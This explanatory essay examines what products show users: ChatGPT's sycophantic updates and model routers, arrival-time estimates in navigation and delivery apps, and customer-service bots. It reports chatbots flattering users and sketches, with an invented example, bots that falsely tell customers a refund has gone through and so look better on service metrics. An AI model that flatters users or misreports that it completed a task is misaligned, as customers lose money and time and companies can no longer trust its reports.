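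The reaction to the April update gives this argument some support. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users hated the new version immediately and complained of unearned praise. One jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI began removing the version three days after its full release. Conlon and Schwardmann's study offers similar support, since its participants wanted to use a better model again but not a more flattering one.

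Vocal users may not be typical, though, and the users in OpenAI's A/B test had liked the same version. OpenAI hasn't reported whether cancellations rose, and it may have withdrawn the version because of public ridicule before any loss of revenue could force it to.

OpenAI's decision to keep GG is a more serious difficulty. That version was also too sycophantic, but customers who wanted correct mathematics and code had a reason to prefer it. A company releases a model as a whole, so it can release one that does better work in one area even though it flatters users in another. A programmer can test the model's code by running it, but may never notice how the same model responds to someone who asks whether to leave a marriage.

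Some paying customers subscribe for help at work and others for companionship. After the complaints about GPT-5, OpenAI let customers choose a chatbot personality such as "candid" or "friendly". This choice lets a company satisfy both groups, but the people most drawn to reassurance may end up with the chatbot least likely to challenge them.

Two months after the reported "Code Orange", Altman responded to competition by declaring a "code red" and telling staff to improve ChatGPT's core functions. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, he postponed advertising and several other projects to do this. Whether such an effort makes answers more truthful depends on how OpenAI measures improvement, because test users had also rated HH an improvement.

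## Model routers: which model answers the user

OpenAI added a model router to ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The router sent each message either to a fast model or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. This determined how often people got the more careful model.

### How a router scores the models

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the router considered the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether the answer needed tools, and anything the user had asked for explicitly, such as "think hard about this". From such clues, a router has to predict how well each model would do before either has answered. A simple rule gives each model a score and picks the higher one:

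score = quality + u × user reaction − t × waiting time − c × cost

Quality is the chance that the answer is correct, and user reaction is the chance that the user will like it. The weights u, t and c set how much each of the other three terms counts compared with quality. This is a simplified rule, not OpenAI's own formula.

Suppose someone asks a hard question about tax, and the router makes these invented predictions:

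| | Fast model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that the user likes the answer | 70% | 70% |
| Waiting time | 0.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Computing cost | 0.2 cents | 2.2 cents |

The user can't check the answer, so their expected reaction is the same for both models. Suppose u is 0.2 and each cent of computing cost lowers the score by 0.05. The result then depends on the weight given to waiting time.

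| Weight on each minute of waiting (t) | Fast model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Once t passes 0.2, the router sends the question to the fast model, and the chance of a correct answer drops from 90% to 60%. An engineer who raised t to make the product feel quicker might not realise how much less accurate it had become. On an easy question, where the fast model is right 97% of the time and the reasoning model 98%, the router picks the fast model even if it gives no weight to waiting time, because the fast model is cheaper. Routing saves time and money with little loss of accuracy when the router can tell easy questions from hard ones.

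The user-reaction term can also favour a more pleasing model. If the fast model were friendlier and 90% of users liked its answer to the tax question, the two models would tie at t = 0.16 instead of t = 0.2. If u were 1 instead of 0.2, the fast model would win at any positive t.

OpenAI said it continually trained its router on three signals: when users switched models, how often they preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. The first two come from users. Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch models, so only the third signal would reliably catch that mistake, and only on questions whose answers OpenAI can check. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gave each signal.

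Predicting which model a message needs is also difficult. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose laboratory studies routing, said in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) that perfecting a router can be as hard as building Amazon's recommendation system. He suspected, but could not confirm, that ChatGPT sometimes sent parts of one request to different models and combined answers that contradicted each other.

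### ChatGPT's router, from launch to removal

OpenAI introduced the router on 7 August 2025 to replace a menu of models that Sam Altman called a "very confusing mess". Many users objected to losing control over which model they got, and Goldman reports that some suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them. OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing. On 12 August it added a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* described this as a shift away from automatic routing. Altman expected most people to stay on Auto.

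The router greatly increased the use of reasoning models. Shortly after launch, Altman said that use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Few free users had chosen a reasoning model themselves, so the default setting affected which model they used far more than the menu did.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users of the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. They would now get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected Thinking by hand. Explanations for the change differ:

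| Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Slow answers reduced the number of daily active users | One unnamed source, to Wired |
| Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience | OpenAI, to Wired, citing user feedback |
| The change would "maximize choice" | OpenAI's release notes |
| The fast model costs less to run | Gizmodo, as its own interpretation |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* repeats Wired's claim about daily users, so it isn't a second source for that claim. It also cites the cost of reasoning models as a factor. OpenAI told Wired that it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved.

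The "maximize choice" explanation is the weakest of the four. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that free users could "still" select Thinking, which implies they already had that option. The change removed the automatic option without adding another.

### Whether speed or cost decided it

The unnamed source's claim is plausible, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Suppose 7% of free users get a slow answer on a given day, and that this makes them 2 percentage points less likely to return the next day. The overall return rate then falls by 0.14 percentage points. If about half of users normally return, OpenAI would need about 2 million users in each group to detect that drop, by the earlier formula for A/B tests. ChatGPT reportedly had around 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so a test of that size was possible, but OpenAI hasn't published any such result.

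Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that OpenAI was counting on many free users not to check which model they had. The savings could be large. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one, raising the share of messages that get reasoning answers from 1% to 7% increases the average cost of a message by about half. This estimate is only rough, because Altman's figures of 1% and 7% may count people instead of messages.

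OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, who also had to wait for reasoning models. That fits the cost explanation, since subscribers help pay for the computing. But it could also fit the speed explanation, because subscribers were more willing to choose reasoning models before the router existed and may have been more patient.

The evidence that paying customers prefer speed is firmer. In September 2025, after complaints that GPT-5 Thinking was slow, OpenAI let these customers choose its thinking time and made a shorter setting the default. On 10 January 2026, it shortened the Standard and Light settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because "we observed users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February, based on testing. OpenAI said it made such changes as it looked for the best balance between answer quality and response speed.

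In January OpenAI had also mistakenly reduced the thinking time on the Extended setting, which users select when they want the model to think longer. The reduction lasted 25 days, until OpenAI restored the earlier level on 4 February.

Shorter thinking also saves OpenAI money, so these cuts don't fully separate speed from cost. An A/B test that delayed the fast model's answers would separate them. The answers and the computing cost would stay the same, so any drop in the number of people who returned would be due to the wait.

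Preferring a quick answer is often sensible, since someone who asks for the capital of Australia gains nothing from a minute of reasoning. With a hard question, however, users notice the wait but may never discover a mistake in a quick answer, so their choices show how much they dislike waiting but not how much accuracy they would knowingly give up. The Decoder therefore argues that OpenAI should have taught users when a slow answer is worth waiting for. It also criticises an "Answer now" button that lets people cut the reasoning short.

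Preferring fast answers is also different from preferring agreeable ones, since a fast answer can still contradict the user. Favouring speed would make ChatGPT more sycophantic only if the faster model were also more agreeable, and neither OpenAI nor Wired's source gave agreeableness as a reason for removing the router.

### Sending emotional messages to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a separate kind of routing for safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post that month that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care (reproduced in Willison, 2025). It decided this for each message separately, and the switch was temporary.

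Turley was responding to what he called "strong reactions" among GPT-4o users. They had chosen that model, but a different one was answering some of their most personal messages. ChatGPT would identify the active model if they asked. Users had already complained in August about losing control over which model answered.

False alarms may have made the switching more annoying. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users have possible psychosis or mania, which is 700 in a million. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and 9,993 by mistake, so about 94% of the people whose messages it rerouted wouldn't have the problem. OpenAI's system covered a much wider range of emotional topics, so its proportion of false alarms could be far lower. But any detector of a rare problem will interrupt many people who don't need help, even if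 it is fairly accurate.

Unlike the scoring rule, safety routing sends certain messages to a particular model even if the user would prefer another. A router tuned only on user reactions might instead send a distressed person to whichever model offered the most comforting agreement. Training on ratings had a similar effect in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

By 3 October, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise and respond better to distress. It reported that this faster model now handled conversations involving distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, and it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant so that people got help sooner.

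When OpenAI removed the router for free users in December, it also stopped sending their distressed messages to specialised models. The Decoder reports that the company justified this by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests. Gizmodo was less sure and hoped OpenAI was right.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Goldman describes users mourning models they had used as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Five days after the launch, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying customers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

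Three days later, on 15 August, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too reserved. It added small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start", and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. The forum users whom Noshin and colleagues studied treated similar stock praise as a warning sign. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer increased errors even on plain factual questions, so a sycophancy test may also miss other harms of warmth.

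The protests are good evidence that some people wanted a familiar, warm manner, but users had other complaints too. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that thousands of users objected and that some thought GPT-5's answers were worse. Developers also complained about performance. People who missed GPT-4o's company may have missed its warmth, its familiar style or its readiness to agree, and restoring the model brought back all three. OpenAI had earlier withdrawn an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it flattered users.

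The warmer GPT-5 could have helped show whether the protesters missed GPT-4o's warmth or its agreement with them. If it had satisfied them without agreeing with them more, warmth would have been the better explanation. But OpenAI had already brought back GPT-4o for paying customers, so those who wanted it didn't have to settle for GPT-5.

It is also unclear how common the attachment was. Only paying subscribers could select the restored model, and SiliconANGLE put their number at about 5 million, less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. People who felt no attachment to GPT-4o had little reason to post about it. A small group can still matter commercially if its members pay every month, which may help explain why OpenAI restored the model so quickly.

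OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It announced the date on 29 January, giving users 15 days' notice, but later gave users of o3, another old model, 90 days. Since December 2025, customers had been able to adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm in its settings, so they could ask a newer model for a similar manner. The retirement shows that a company may withdraw a model even when paying customers are attached to it and have already protested once.

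### How ChatGPT chooses in late 2026

OpenAI planned from the start to replace the router with a single model that combined the fast and reasoning abilities, according to its *GPT-5 system card*. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a large step in that direction. From 6 August 2026, one model gave both quick and slow answers on the Plus and Pro plans, and customers used a slider to set how long it thought.

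On 14 September, OpenAI stopped switching Plus and Pro users automatically from Instant to a higher thinking level. In 2025, writing "think hard about this" could lead the router to choose the reasoning model. Now, OpenAI explains, asking for deeper thought in a message doesn't change the level, and the user has to move the slider. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and its release notes, the arrangements at the end of October 2026 were as follows:

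| Situation | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| A free or Go user asks a hard question | Uses Luna, a smaller model, which reasons for longer if the user selects Think |
| A Plus or Pro user asks a hard question on Instant | Stays on Instant |
| A Business user asks a hard question on Instant | Can think for longer automatically, if the setting is on |
| A Plus or Pro user's message raises a safety concern | Can switch automatically |
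| A subscriber reaches a usage limit | May continue with another model |

The last row covers routing by cost. On the $200 Pro plan, for example, a customer who uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium level.

The default matters more when users choose the model themselves, because very few free users chose a reasoning model before the router was introduced. OpenAI reports that the default answers have improved. In its internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, if 20% of the older model's answers had contained an error, the new rates would be about 8% and 6%. The figures need independent confirmation because OpenAI tested its own models. If they hold up, free users may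 have gained more accuracy from the better default than they lost when the router was removed.

Automatic routing could still return. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that a system of several models lets a company upgrade one part without disturbing the rest. You added that routing lets companies keep using older models for facts that rarely change, instead of wasting what they spent on training them.

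OpenAI has also tried to shorten the wait itself. Since April 2026, ChatGPT has been able to answer common factual questions faster when it has a high-confidence answer ready. GPT-6, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT on 7 October, can start answering while it is still thinking and add further findings later. This eases the conflict between speed and accuracy, but people who leave after the first few lines will miss any later additions.

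## Navigation and delivery: which arrival time the user is shown

Unlike ChatGPT's router, navigation, ride and delivery apps show users their predictions, as estimated arrival times that users can check against the clock. A trip could take any of a range of times, but the app usually shows only one. A short estimate is more attractive to people deciding whether to go or order, while a long one is easier to beat, so a company that wants to please its users has reasons to err in either direction.

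### From many possible times to one

A routing engine divides the roads into short segments, estimates how long each one will take in current traffic, and adds up the times along the best route. Drivers miss turns, take other roads and look for somewhere to stop, so the total is often wrong. *DeeprETA* (Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program, trained on past trips, that Uber uses to correct it.

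Suppose ten past trips on one route took 20, 20, 21, 22, 22, 24, 25, 27, 30 and 39 minutes. The median, halfway between the two middle trips, is 23 minutes. The mean is 25, because the 39-minute trip raises it. The app could show 23, 25 or 30 minutes, all of which are correct summaries of these trips. If it shows 23, the driver is late on five of the ten trips. At 25, the driver is late on three, and at 30, on one.

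Engineers choose between such numbers with a loss function, a rule that says how bad each error is. One common rule is the quantile loss:

late trip: loss = q × (actual time − time shown)

early trip: loss = (1 − q) × (time shown − actual time)

The number q lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, a minute late costs as much as a minute early, and above 0.5 it costs more. Moving the displayed time one minute later saves q on every late trip and adds 1 − q on every early one. If p is the share of trips that are late, the average saving is

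q × p − (1 − q) × (1 − p) = p + q − 1

This is positive as long as p is above 1 − q. The best displayed time therefore leaves a share 1 − q of trips late, which is half of them when q is 0.5 and a tenth when q is 0.9. A company that penalises lateness more heavily will show a later time.

The table adds up the errors over the ten trips. In the last three columns, a minute late counts as much as one, two or six minutes early, respectively.

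| Time shown | Late trips | Total minutes late | Total minutes early | Cost, equal | Cost, double | Cost, six times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
| 23 | 5 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 190 |
| 25 | 3 | 21 | 21 | 42 | 63 | 147 |
| 30 | 1 | 9 | 59 | 68 | 77 | 113 |

The estimate with the lowest total penalty is 23 minutes if early and late minutes count equally, 25 if late minutes count double, and 30 if they count six times as much. A company that mainly feared losing customers to a rival showing faster times could give early minutes more weight instead. If a minute early counted five times as much as a minute late, the estimate with the lowest penalty would be 20 minutes, and eight trips in ten would be late.

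Uber's published rule is a variant called an asymmetric Huber loss. With e as the actual time minus the time shown, it starts from

h(e) = e²/2 if the error is smaller than δ, and δ|e| − δ²/2 otherwise

It then multiplies h(e) by ω if the trip was shorter than the time shown, and by 1 − ω if it was longer, so an ω below 0.5 penalises late arrivals more than early ones. Squaring makes a ten-minute error count much more than two five-minute errors, and the cutoff δ stops a few extreme trips from dominating the result. If δ is larger than every error and lateness counts three times as much as earliness, the best time to show for the ten trips is about 27.7 minutes.

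Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues write that being early is less of a problem than being late, but they don't publish the value of ω that Uber uses. They also explain that fares require the mean, while the times users see may call for quantiles or similar measures. A rider's price and displayed wait can therefore come from different summaries of one forecast.

Uber has a strong reason to make the underlying forecast accurate. The engineers say that cutting its error by even a few per cent is worth tens of millions of dollars a year, because Uber also uses the forecast to match drivers with riders. But even with an accurate forecast, the company can still choose which part of the range to display.

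### When one number misleads

An estimate of 23 minutes misleads someone who treats it as guaranteed. A traveller who leaves 25 minutes before a train departs would miss it three times in ten. If the app also showed that nine trips in ten take 30 minutes or less, the traveller could decide how much risk to accept.

The choice of number can also change which route looks best. Suppose a second road always takes 24 minutes. On the first road, the median trip takes 23 minutes, the mean is 25, and nine trips in ten finish within 30. An app that compares medians recommends the first road, but an app that compares either of the other two numbers recommends the second. Someone with no appointment loses little by following the median, but someone with a train to catch is better off taking the second road.

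People can learn to allow for an app that is always cautious or always optimistic, but this is harder when they compare two apps that use different rules. If one delivery service shows the median arrival time and its competitor shows a time it meets nine times in ten, the first looks faster even if their couriers are equally quick. Showing the probability of arrival by each stated time would make the two comparable.

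A range also helps if it is narrow enough to plan with. "20 to 30 minutes" covers nine of the ten trips and shows the driver that the time is uncertain. The driver still doesn't know how likely a longer trip is unless the app adds the probability.

### Which estimates people prefer

*How Should Time Estimates Be Structured to Increase Customer Satisfaction?* (Hu, Gaertig and Dietvorst, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 5,323 participants, on whether people prefer time estimates given as ranges. The team's earlier conference poster, *How Should Time Estimates be Structured to Increase Consumer Satisfaction?*, covers nine studies with 6,301 people and details several of them. Participants saw 20 simulated deliveries or drives, each with the app's estimate and the actual time, and then rated the app.

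In the poster's first study, actual delivery times averaged 45 minutes, and about 80% fell between 35 and 55 minutes. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale from the first two studies.

| Estimate shown | First study (698 people) | Second study (599 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 4.81 | 4.62 |
| 40–50 minutes | 5.32 | – |
| 35–55 minutes | 5.37 | 5.31 |
| 15–75 minutes | – | 4.32 |

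In this case, admitting uncertainty made people more satisfied. They preferred a range to a single time unless the range was too wide to be informative. They even preferred 35–55 minutes to a single estimate of 55, so they weren't just reacting to fewer late deliveries. Both estimates are late equally often, but people who see the range also learn that the food may come much sooner. According to Chicago Booth's *Late Deliveries Annoy Customers . . . but Don’t Have To*, participants who had seen a moderate range were also less likely to consider a late delivery unexpectedly late.

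People like cautious estimates, which overestimate the time, more for food delivery than for navigation. In two studies with 801 and 998 people, participants liked a food delivery app that overestimated times at least as much as one that gave its best guess. In a study of a navigation app with 888 people, they preferred the best guess. When 371 people rated cautious estimates for one kind of app or the other, ratings were 0.84 points higher for food delivery. Most of that gap was associated with how pleased people were when something due in 55 minutes took 45.

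Which estimate people prefer seems to depend more on whether an early arrival would be a problem than on whether they are ordering food or driving. Another study asked 1,088 people to imagine ordering either dinner to their house while at work or dessert while at home. For dinner, the best guess scored 4.57 and the cautious estimate 4.27. For dessert, the cautious estimate scored higher, at 4.62 to 4.28. People at home welcome an early dessert, but a dinner delivered before they get home may go cold.

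The experiments measured satisfaction after people had seen how accurate an app was. They didn't test whether a customer would choose a service that showed "35–55 minutes" over one that showed "40 minutes". In his online portfolio, Pranav Dhingra, who worked on delivery estimates, describes an A/B test of displayed ranges. Late deliveries fell by 9.28%, and neither clicks nor orders changed significantly. This is weak evidence because outsiders can't check his account. He also counted a delivery as late only if it came after the end of the displayed range, so a wider range would reduce lateness even if no meal came sooner.

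### Early meals and later orders

Records from a food delivery platform suggest that cautious estimates can bring customers back. *Strategic expectations* compares customers' later purchases while holding the actual delivery time constant. When the estimate was longer, so that the food came earlier than expected, customers were more likely to order again from the platform and the same restaurant within two weeks, and less likely to order from the platform's other restaurants. The effect was weaker among frequent customers, who may already have known how reliable the service was.

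About 30% of orders were late. Orders with very short estimates were late on average, while those with longer estimates tended to be early. To separate the effect of the estimate from other causes, the analysis used the average estimate on the same restaurant's other orders that day. This method assumes that those estimates affect whether a customer returns only through the customer's own estimate. That assumption may fail on days when a busy kitchen also makes mistakes. The data also cover only people who placed an order, not those who saw a long estimate and closed the app, so the results can't show whether a longer estimate increases sales overall.

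Companies can count lost orders immediately, but the effect of disappointing customers takes longer to appear. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (Qiu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber tries to measure that effect. Uber compares customers' later behaviour after delayed and punctual deliveries, weighting the orders so that the two groups match on features such as time of day and basket size. It then estimates the long-run effect of a small change in the overall delay rate. The method assumes that delays are effectively random among orders that match on these features.

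Uber keeps the real results confidential. In a simulated marketplace, the researchers assume that one delay might reduce a customer's tendency to order by 30%, and that a second in a row could cut it to less than half. If real customers also become less likely to order with each delay, a short A/B test could favour a displayed time that is too early.

### Apple Maps, Google Maps and Waze

The best-known public comparison of navigation apps is an informal test by Artur Grabowski, a manager at Adobe. He recorded 120 trips, mostly in 2017, and published the results in 2018. According to iPhone in Canada's *Comparison*, he chose at random which app to follow on each trip, so he followed each about 40 times.

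MacDailyNews' *Apple Maps vs Google Maps vs Waze* (2018) gives his figures. The last column applies his average errors to a 30-minute estimate.

| App | Estimate compared with Google Maps | Actual time compared with the app's own estimate | Actual time if the app showed 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Maps | 8% longer | 1% faster | 29.7 minutes |
| Google Maps | – | 2% slower | 30.6 minutes |
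| Waze | 3% shorter | 11% slower | 33.3 minutes |

Apple Maps slightly overestimated travel times, and Waze underestimated them. After he allowed for these errors, Google Maps got him to his destination fastest. AppleInsider notes that he drove only in the San Francisco Bay Area, that a third of the routes were for his commute, and that the companies keep changing their software. If his individual trips typically missed the estimate by 15%, the average over 40 trips would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Apple's and Google's small errors could then be due to chance, but Waze's probably could not.

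The Map Room's *Apple, Google and Waze* quotes Grabowski as arguing that Waze earns advertising money when people use it, so it gains by showing short times that few drivers will check. Apple earns nothing directly from Maps, so it can be cautious. This explanation is conjecture, since he had no evidence about how either company set its estimates. Google, which owns both Waze and Google Maps, earns most of its money from advertising, yet the estimates in Google Maps were only slightly too short.

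An app can also underestimate travel times without anyone intending it. Suppose two routes both take 25 minutes, and the app's estimate for each is equally likely to be 3 minutes too low or 3 too high. The app recommends whichever looks faster. Three times in four, at least one estimate is too low and the app shows 22 minutes. Otherwise it shows 28. The average displayed time is 23.5 minutes, although the individual estimates are right on average. The error grows as the app compares more routes, so an app that checks more shortcuts may look more optimistic for this reason alone.

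Upworthy's *Google Maps, Apple Maps, or Waze* describes a newer comparison that used far more data. Flo Crivello, a former Uber employee, said that the company had compared the three apps on millions of trips and that Apple Maps offered the shortest routes. He didn't publish the data, and an app that finds the shortest route can still misstate how long it takes.

### Waits before and after booking a ride

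Some riders suspect that ride apps show a short wait to win the booking and a longer one afterwards. Ride companies have an incentive to do this. Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020) used random variation in waits and prices at Lyft, with more than 14 million observations, and found that riders valued their time at about $19 an hour. At that rate, showing a wait three minutes shorter would attract riders about as much as a 95-cent discount, if they believed it.

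Riders compare apps less often than this argument suggests. ThePrint cites research in which only 16.1% of riders who opened one app also opened the other. A short displayed wait could still persuade someone to book a ride instead of walking or taking a bus.

Shah, Kumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Travel time estimation accuracy in developing regions*, collected data on 610 Uber bookings by 34 people in and around Delhi. The wait shown before a booking could differ considerably from the one shown just after it. The researchers think this is because the first estimate is based on all nearby cars and the second on the assigned driver. They did not establish that the first estimate is systematically shorter.

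Waits were usually longer than the app estimated, even after booking. Fewer than 20% of the 437 completed rides began by the time first estimated after booking. The wait typically exceeded that estimate by about 5 minutes, and in the worst cases by over 20. On one ride, the estimate started at 11 minutes but the car took almost 21, and the countdown repeatedly stopped or jumped back up. Riders or drivers cancelled 28.4% of all bookings.

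Shah and colleagues point out that riders in India could cancel for free in the first five minutes but had to pay a fee after that. An estimate that was too low could keep people waiting until the fee applied. The researchers leave open whether Uber deliberately shortened its estimates, drivers moved slowly on purpose, or the forecasts were just poor. They also found that the errors in Google's estimates for 236 of the rides had a very similar distribution. Google had no cancellation fee to collect, so this suggests that Delhi's traffic and drivers are generally hard to forecast.

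Users of DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, have similar complaints. For *A Mixed-Methods Study of Wait Time Perception and Discrepancy*, Wang, Singh and Zhang (2025) interviewed 52 passengers and 50 drivers and analysed records of more than 36.6 million rides. Both groups reported gaps between the wait shown before a request and the actual wait, which includes the time DiDi needs to find a driver as well as the driver's journey. In the paper's illustration, the app shows 2 minutes before the request, but the driver's journey alone takes 6 minutes. Passengers said such errors disrupted their plans and upset them.

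This evidence supports the claim that the wait shown before booking is often unreliable, but not that companies shorten it on purpose. If the nearest driver declines or takes another passenger, the wait normally gets longer, so an estimate based on the nearest car will tend to be too short even if nobody deliberately shortens it. Proving intent would require company documents or a test in which the estimates before and after booking used the same car and traffic data. Researchers at Princeton have set up a study in which people screenshot ride and delivery estimates for two weeks and submit them with their order records. This could at least show how large the errors are and whether the estimates tend to be too short or too long.

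### The time it takes to park

An app can predict the drive perfectly and still mislead someone about when they will arrive. *Probability-Aware Parking Selection* (Hickert, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes time-to-drive, which ends at the destination or car park, from time-to-arrive, which includes finding a space and walking to the destination. Navigation apps normally show only time-to-drive for cars but include the walk and the wait in public transport times, so comparing the two creates what the paper calls a "structurally optimistic bias" in favour of driving.

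If a driver goes to one car park and waits there until a space opens, the researchers calculate the expected time as

drive + walk + (wait per attempt / chance of finding a space)

A lower chance of success means more attempts on average. With a 15-minute drive, a 10-minute walk, 5 minutes per attempt and a 45% chance that each attempt succeeds, the trip takes about 36 minutes on average. An app that counted only the drive would show 15 minutes.

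Hickert and colleagues used parking data from Seattle to simulate trips to a busy market and a quieter botanical garden, on a weekday and a weekend. Some drivers went to the nearest car park and waited for a space. Others moved on if it was full, and a third group chose car parks using estimates of where they would find space. Even with the best of these informed strategies, the average time-to-arrive was 67% to 123% longer than the time-to-drive. For drivers who waited at the nearest car park, it was up to 462% longer.

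At the market, the drive took 10 minutes and public transport took 18 to 22, so an app showing only the drive time would make driving look about twice as fast. With parking and walking included, the best driving strategies took about 19 to 22 minutes. At the garden on the weekday, the drive alone took 6 minutes and the best strategy took 10. Every simulated driver found a space on the first try, so the extra 4 minutes were almost entirely walking. An app could include the walking time without predicting whether any space is free.

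The percentages come from simulations of two destinations on two days, so they may not apply elsewhere. There is no evidence that the companies leave out parking to make driving look better. Parking sensors are expensive, and reliable data on free spaces is scarce. Uber's correction program can learn some of this extra time because it trains on when trips actually end, whereas a navigation app may lose track of the user once the car stops.

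The MIT team proposes estimating parking availability with data from the phones and cars of people who recently tried to park. Newser's *MIT Model Has a Lesson for Navigation Apps* (2026) reports that the team has shared its findings with app makers and is now examining other time missing from travel estimates, including waits for rides.

### Displays meant to reassure

Designers use the term benevolent deception for a display that misinforms people for their own good. *Clock is ticking*, a paper on waiting and customer satisfaction, cites an old example from a 1991 account, in which Disney's parks overstated the waits posted at their attractions so that visitors would never queue longer than they expected. Visitors were happier when the wait was shorter than posted, but some may have skipped a ride they had time for.

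Such displays can also benefit the company. The University of Cincinnati's *HBR* (2020), a summary of an article in *Harvard Business Review*, describes research on people waiting to speak to a company representative. Callers who had waited longer than they expected talked for longer once they got through, perhaps because they complained or asked for more to make up for the delay. The researchers suggest that a company could quote longer waits than it expects, answer sooner than it said, and serve more customers in the same time. A restaurant might free its tables sooner this way.

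Overstating a wait does less harm than understating it when an early arrival doesn't inconvenience the customer. It does more harm when people act on the number, for example by leaving home too early or giving up on a service they needed. In either case, if the company's records show that nine in ten callers get through within 15 minutes, it could reassure people honestly by telling them so.

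## Customer service: what the bot promises

People usually discover a wrong arrival time within the hour, but a customer told that a refund is on its way may wait weeks before finding out that it isn't. Customer-service bots also speak for a company, which may have to honour what they say.

### From a message to an action

The company first writes standing instructions that set the bot's manner and limits, such as a ban on discounts above 10%. When a customer writes in, software searches the company's help pages for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the message. Many bots can also carry out tasks. IBM's *借助 AI 加速客户服务响应时间*, a guide for business customers, gives the example of a product that arrives damaged. The bot checks the order and decides whether the claim is valid, then orders a replacement, creates a return label and confirms the exchange. If staff have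 to take over, it writes them a summary of the conversation.

The bot may make a false promise because the search returns an outdated policy, the model adds a condition that no policy contains, or the payment system rejects a refund without notifying the bot. A company can have ordinary software check every refund against the rules, which stops customers from talking the model into paying out money. But the model can still falsely write that a refund has gone through, unless something also compares its replies with the company's records.

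### What the usual measures miss

Companies that introduce a service bot mostly look at response time, the share of cases resolved and staff time saved, according to *行銷線上／建立責任機制 完善 AI 客服*, a business column from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. The column describes a business customer who complained that a new system wouldn't work. The bot sent instructions and a tutorial within three seconds, but a week later the customer still wasn't using the system because of resistance among its own staff.

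False promises can improve all the usual customer service metrics at once. In an invented example, 1,000 customers contact a company, and 200 of them need a refund that the bot can't arrange. One bot passes those 200 to staff, who pay the refunds. Another tells the 200 customers that their money is on its way and closes the chat. Each chat costs $1, and each case that reaches staff costs another $10. Customers who think their problem is solved rate the service 4.5 out of 5, and those who have to wait for staff rate it 3.5.

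| | Bot that hands over | Bot that promises |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed without staff | 80% | 100% |
| Customer satisfaction score | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Cost per case | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Problems actually solved | 100% | 80% |

Suppose 150 of the 200 customers later notice that no money has arrived and go straight to staff. The second bot then costs $2.50 per case, still less than the honest bot, because the other 50 customers give up. The company would see even that increase only if it linked the later contacts to the original chats.

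Globes' *אפשר לדבר עם נציג, לעזאזל!?!* describes an Israeli woman who spent three days asking a courier company's bot about a missing parcel. The bot promised that it would arrive within a few days. It didn't, but she quickly received a satisfaction survey. The timing of that survey matters as much as it did for the failed booking described earlier.

Companies have a strong financial reason to accept such flaws. unwire.hk's *網購 AI 答非所問有得救 中國 9 月推客服新標準 規定緊急情況即轉真人* (2026) reports that a human agent in China costs about 3,000 yuan a month and the cheapest bots cost 99 yuan. These figures are for a salary and a software subscription, so they don't show how much it costs to solve the same problems with each.

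In a Qualtrics survey reported in *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026), nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. This implies that most saw some benefit, but the failure rate was four times the rate for AI use in general. Small blames companies that count turning a customer away as a success.

### Pleasing the customer or protecting the company

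A service bot can be under pressure to please the customer by granting a discount, promising a refund or claiming that a task succeeded. It can also be under pressure to save the company money by closing cases early or making a remedy hard to get. A false "your refund is on its way" can do both, by comforting the customer and sparing the company's staff a call.

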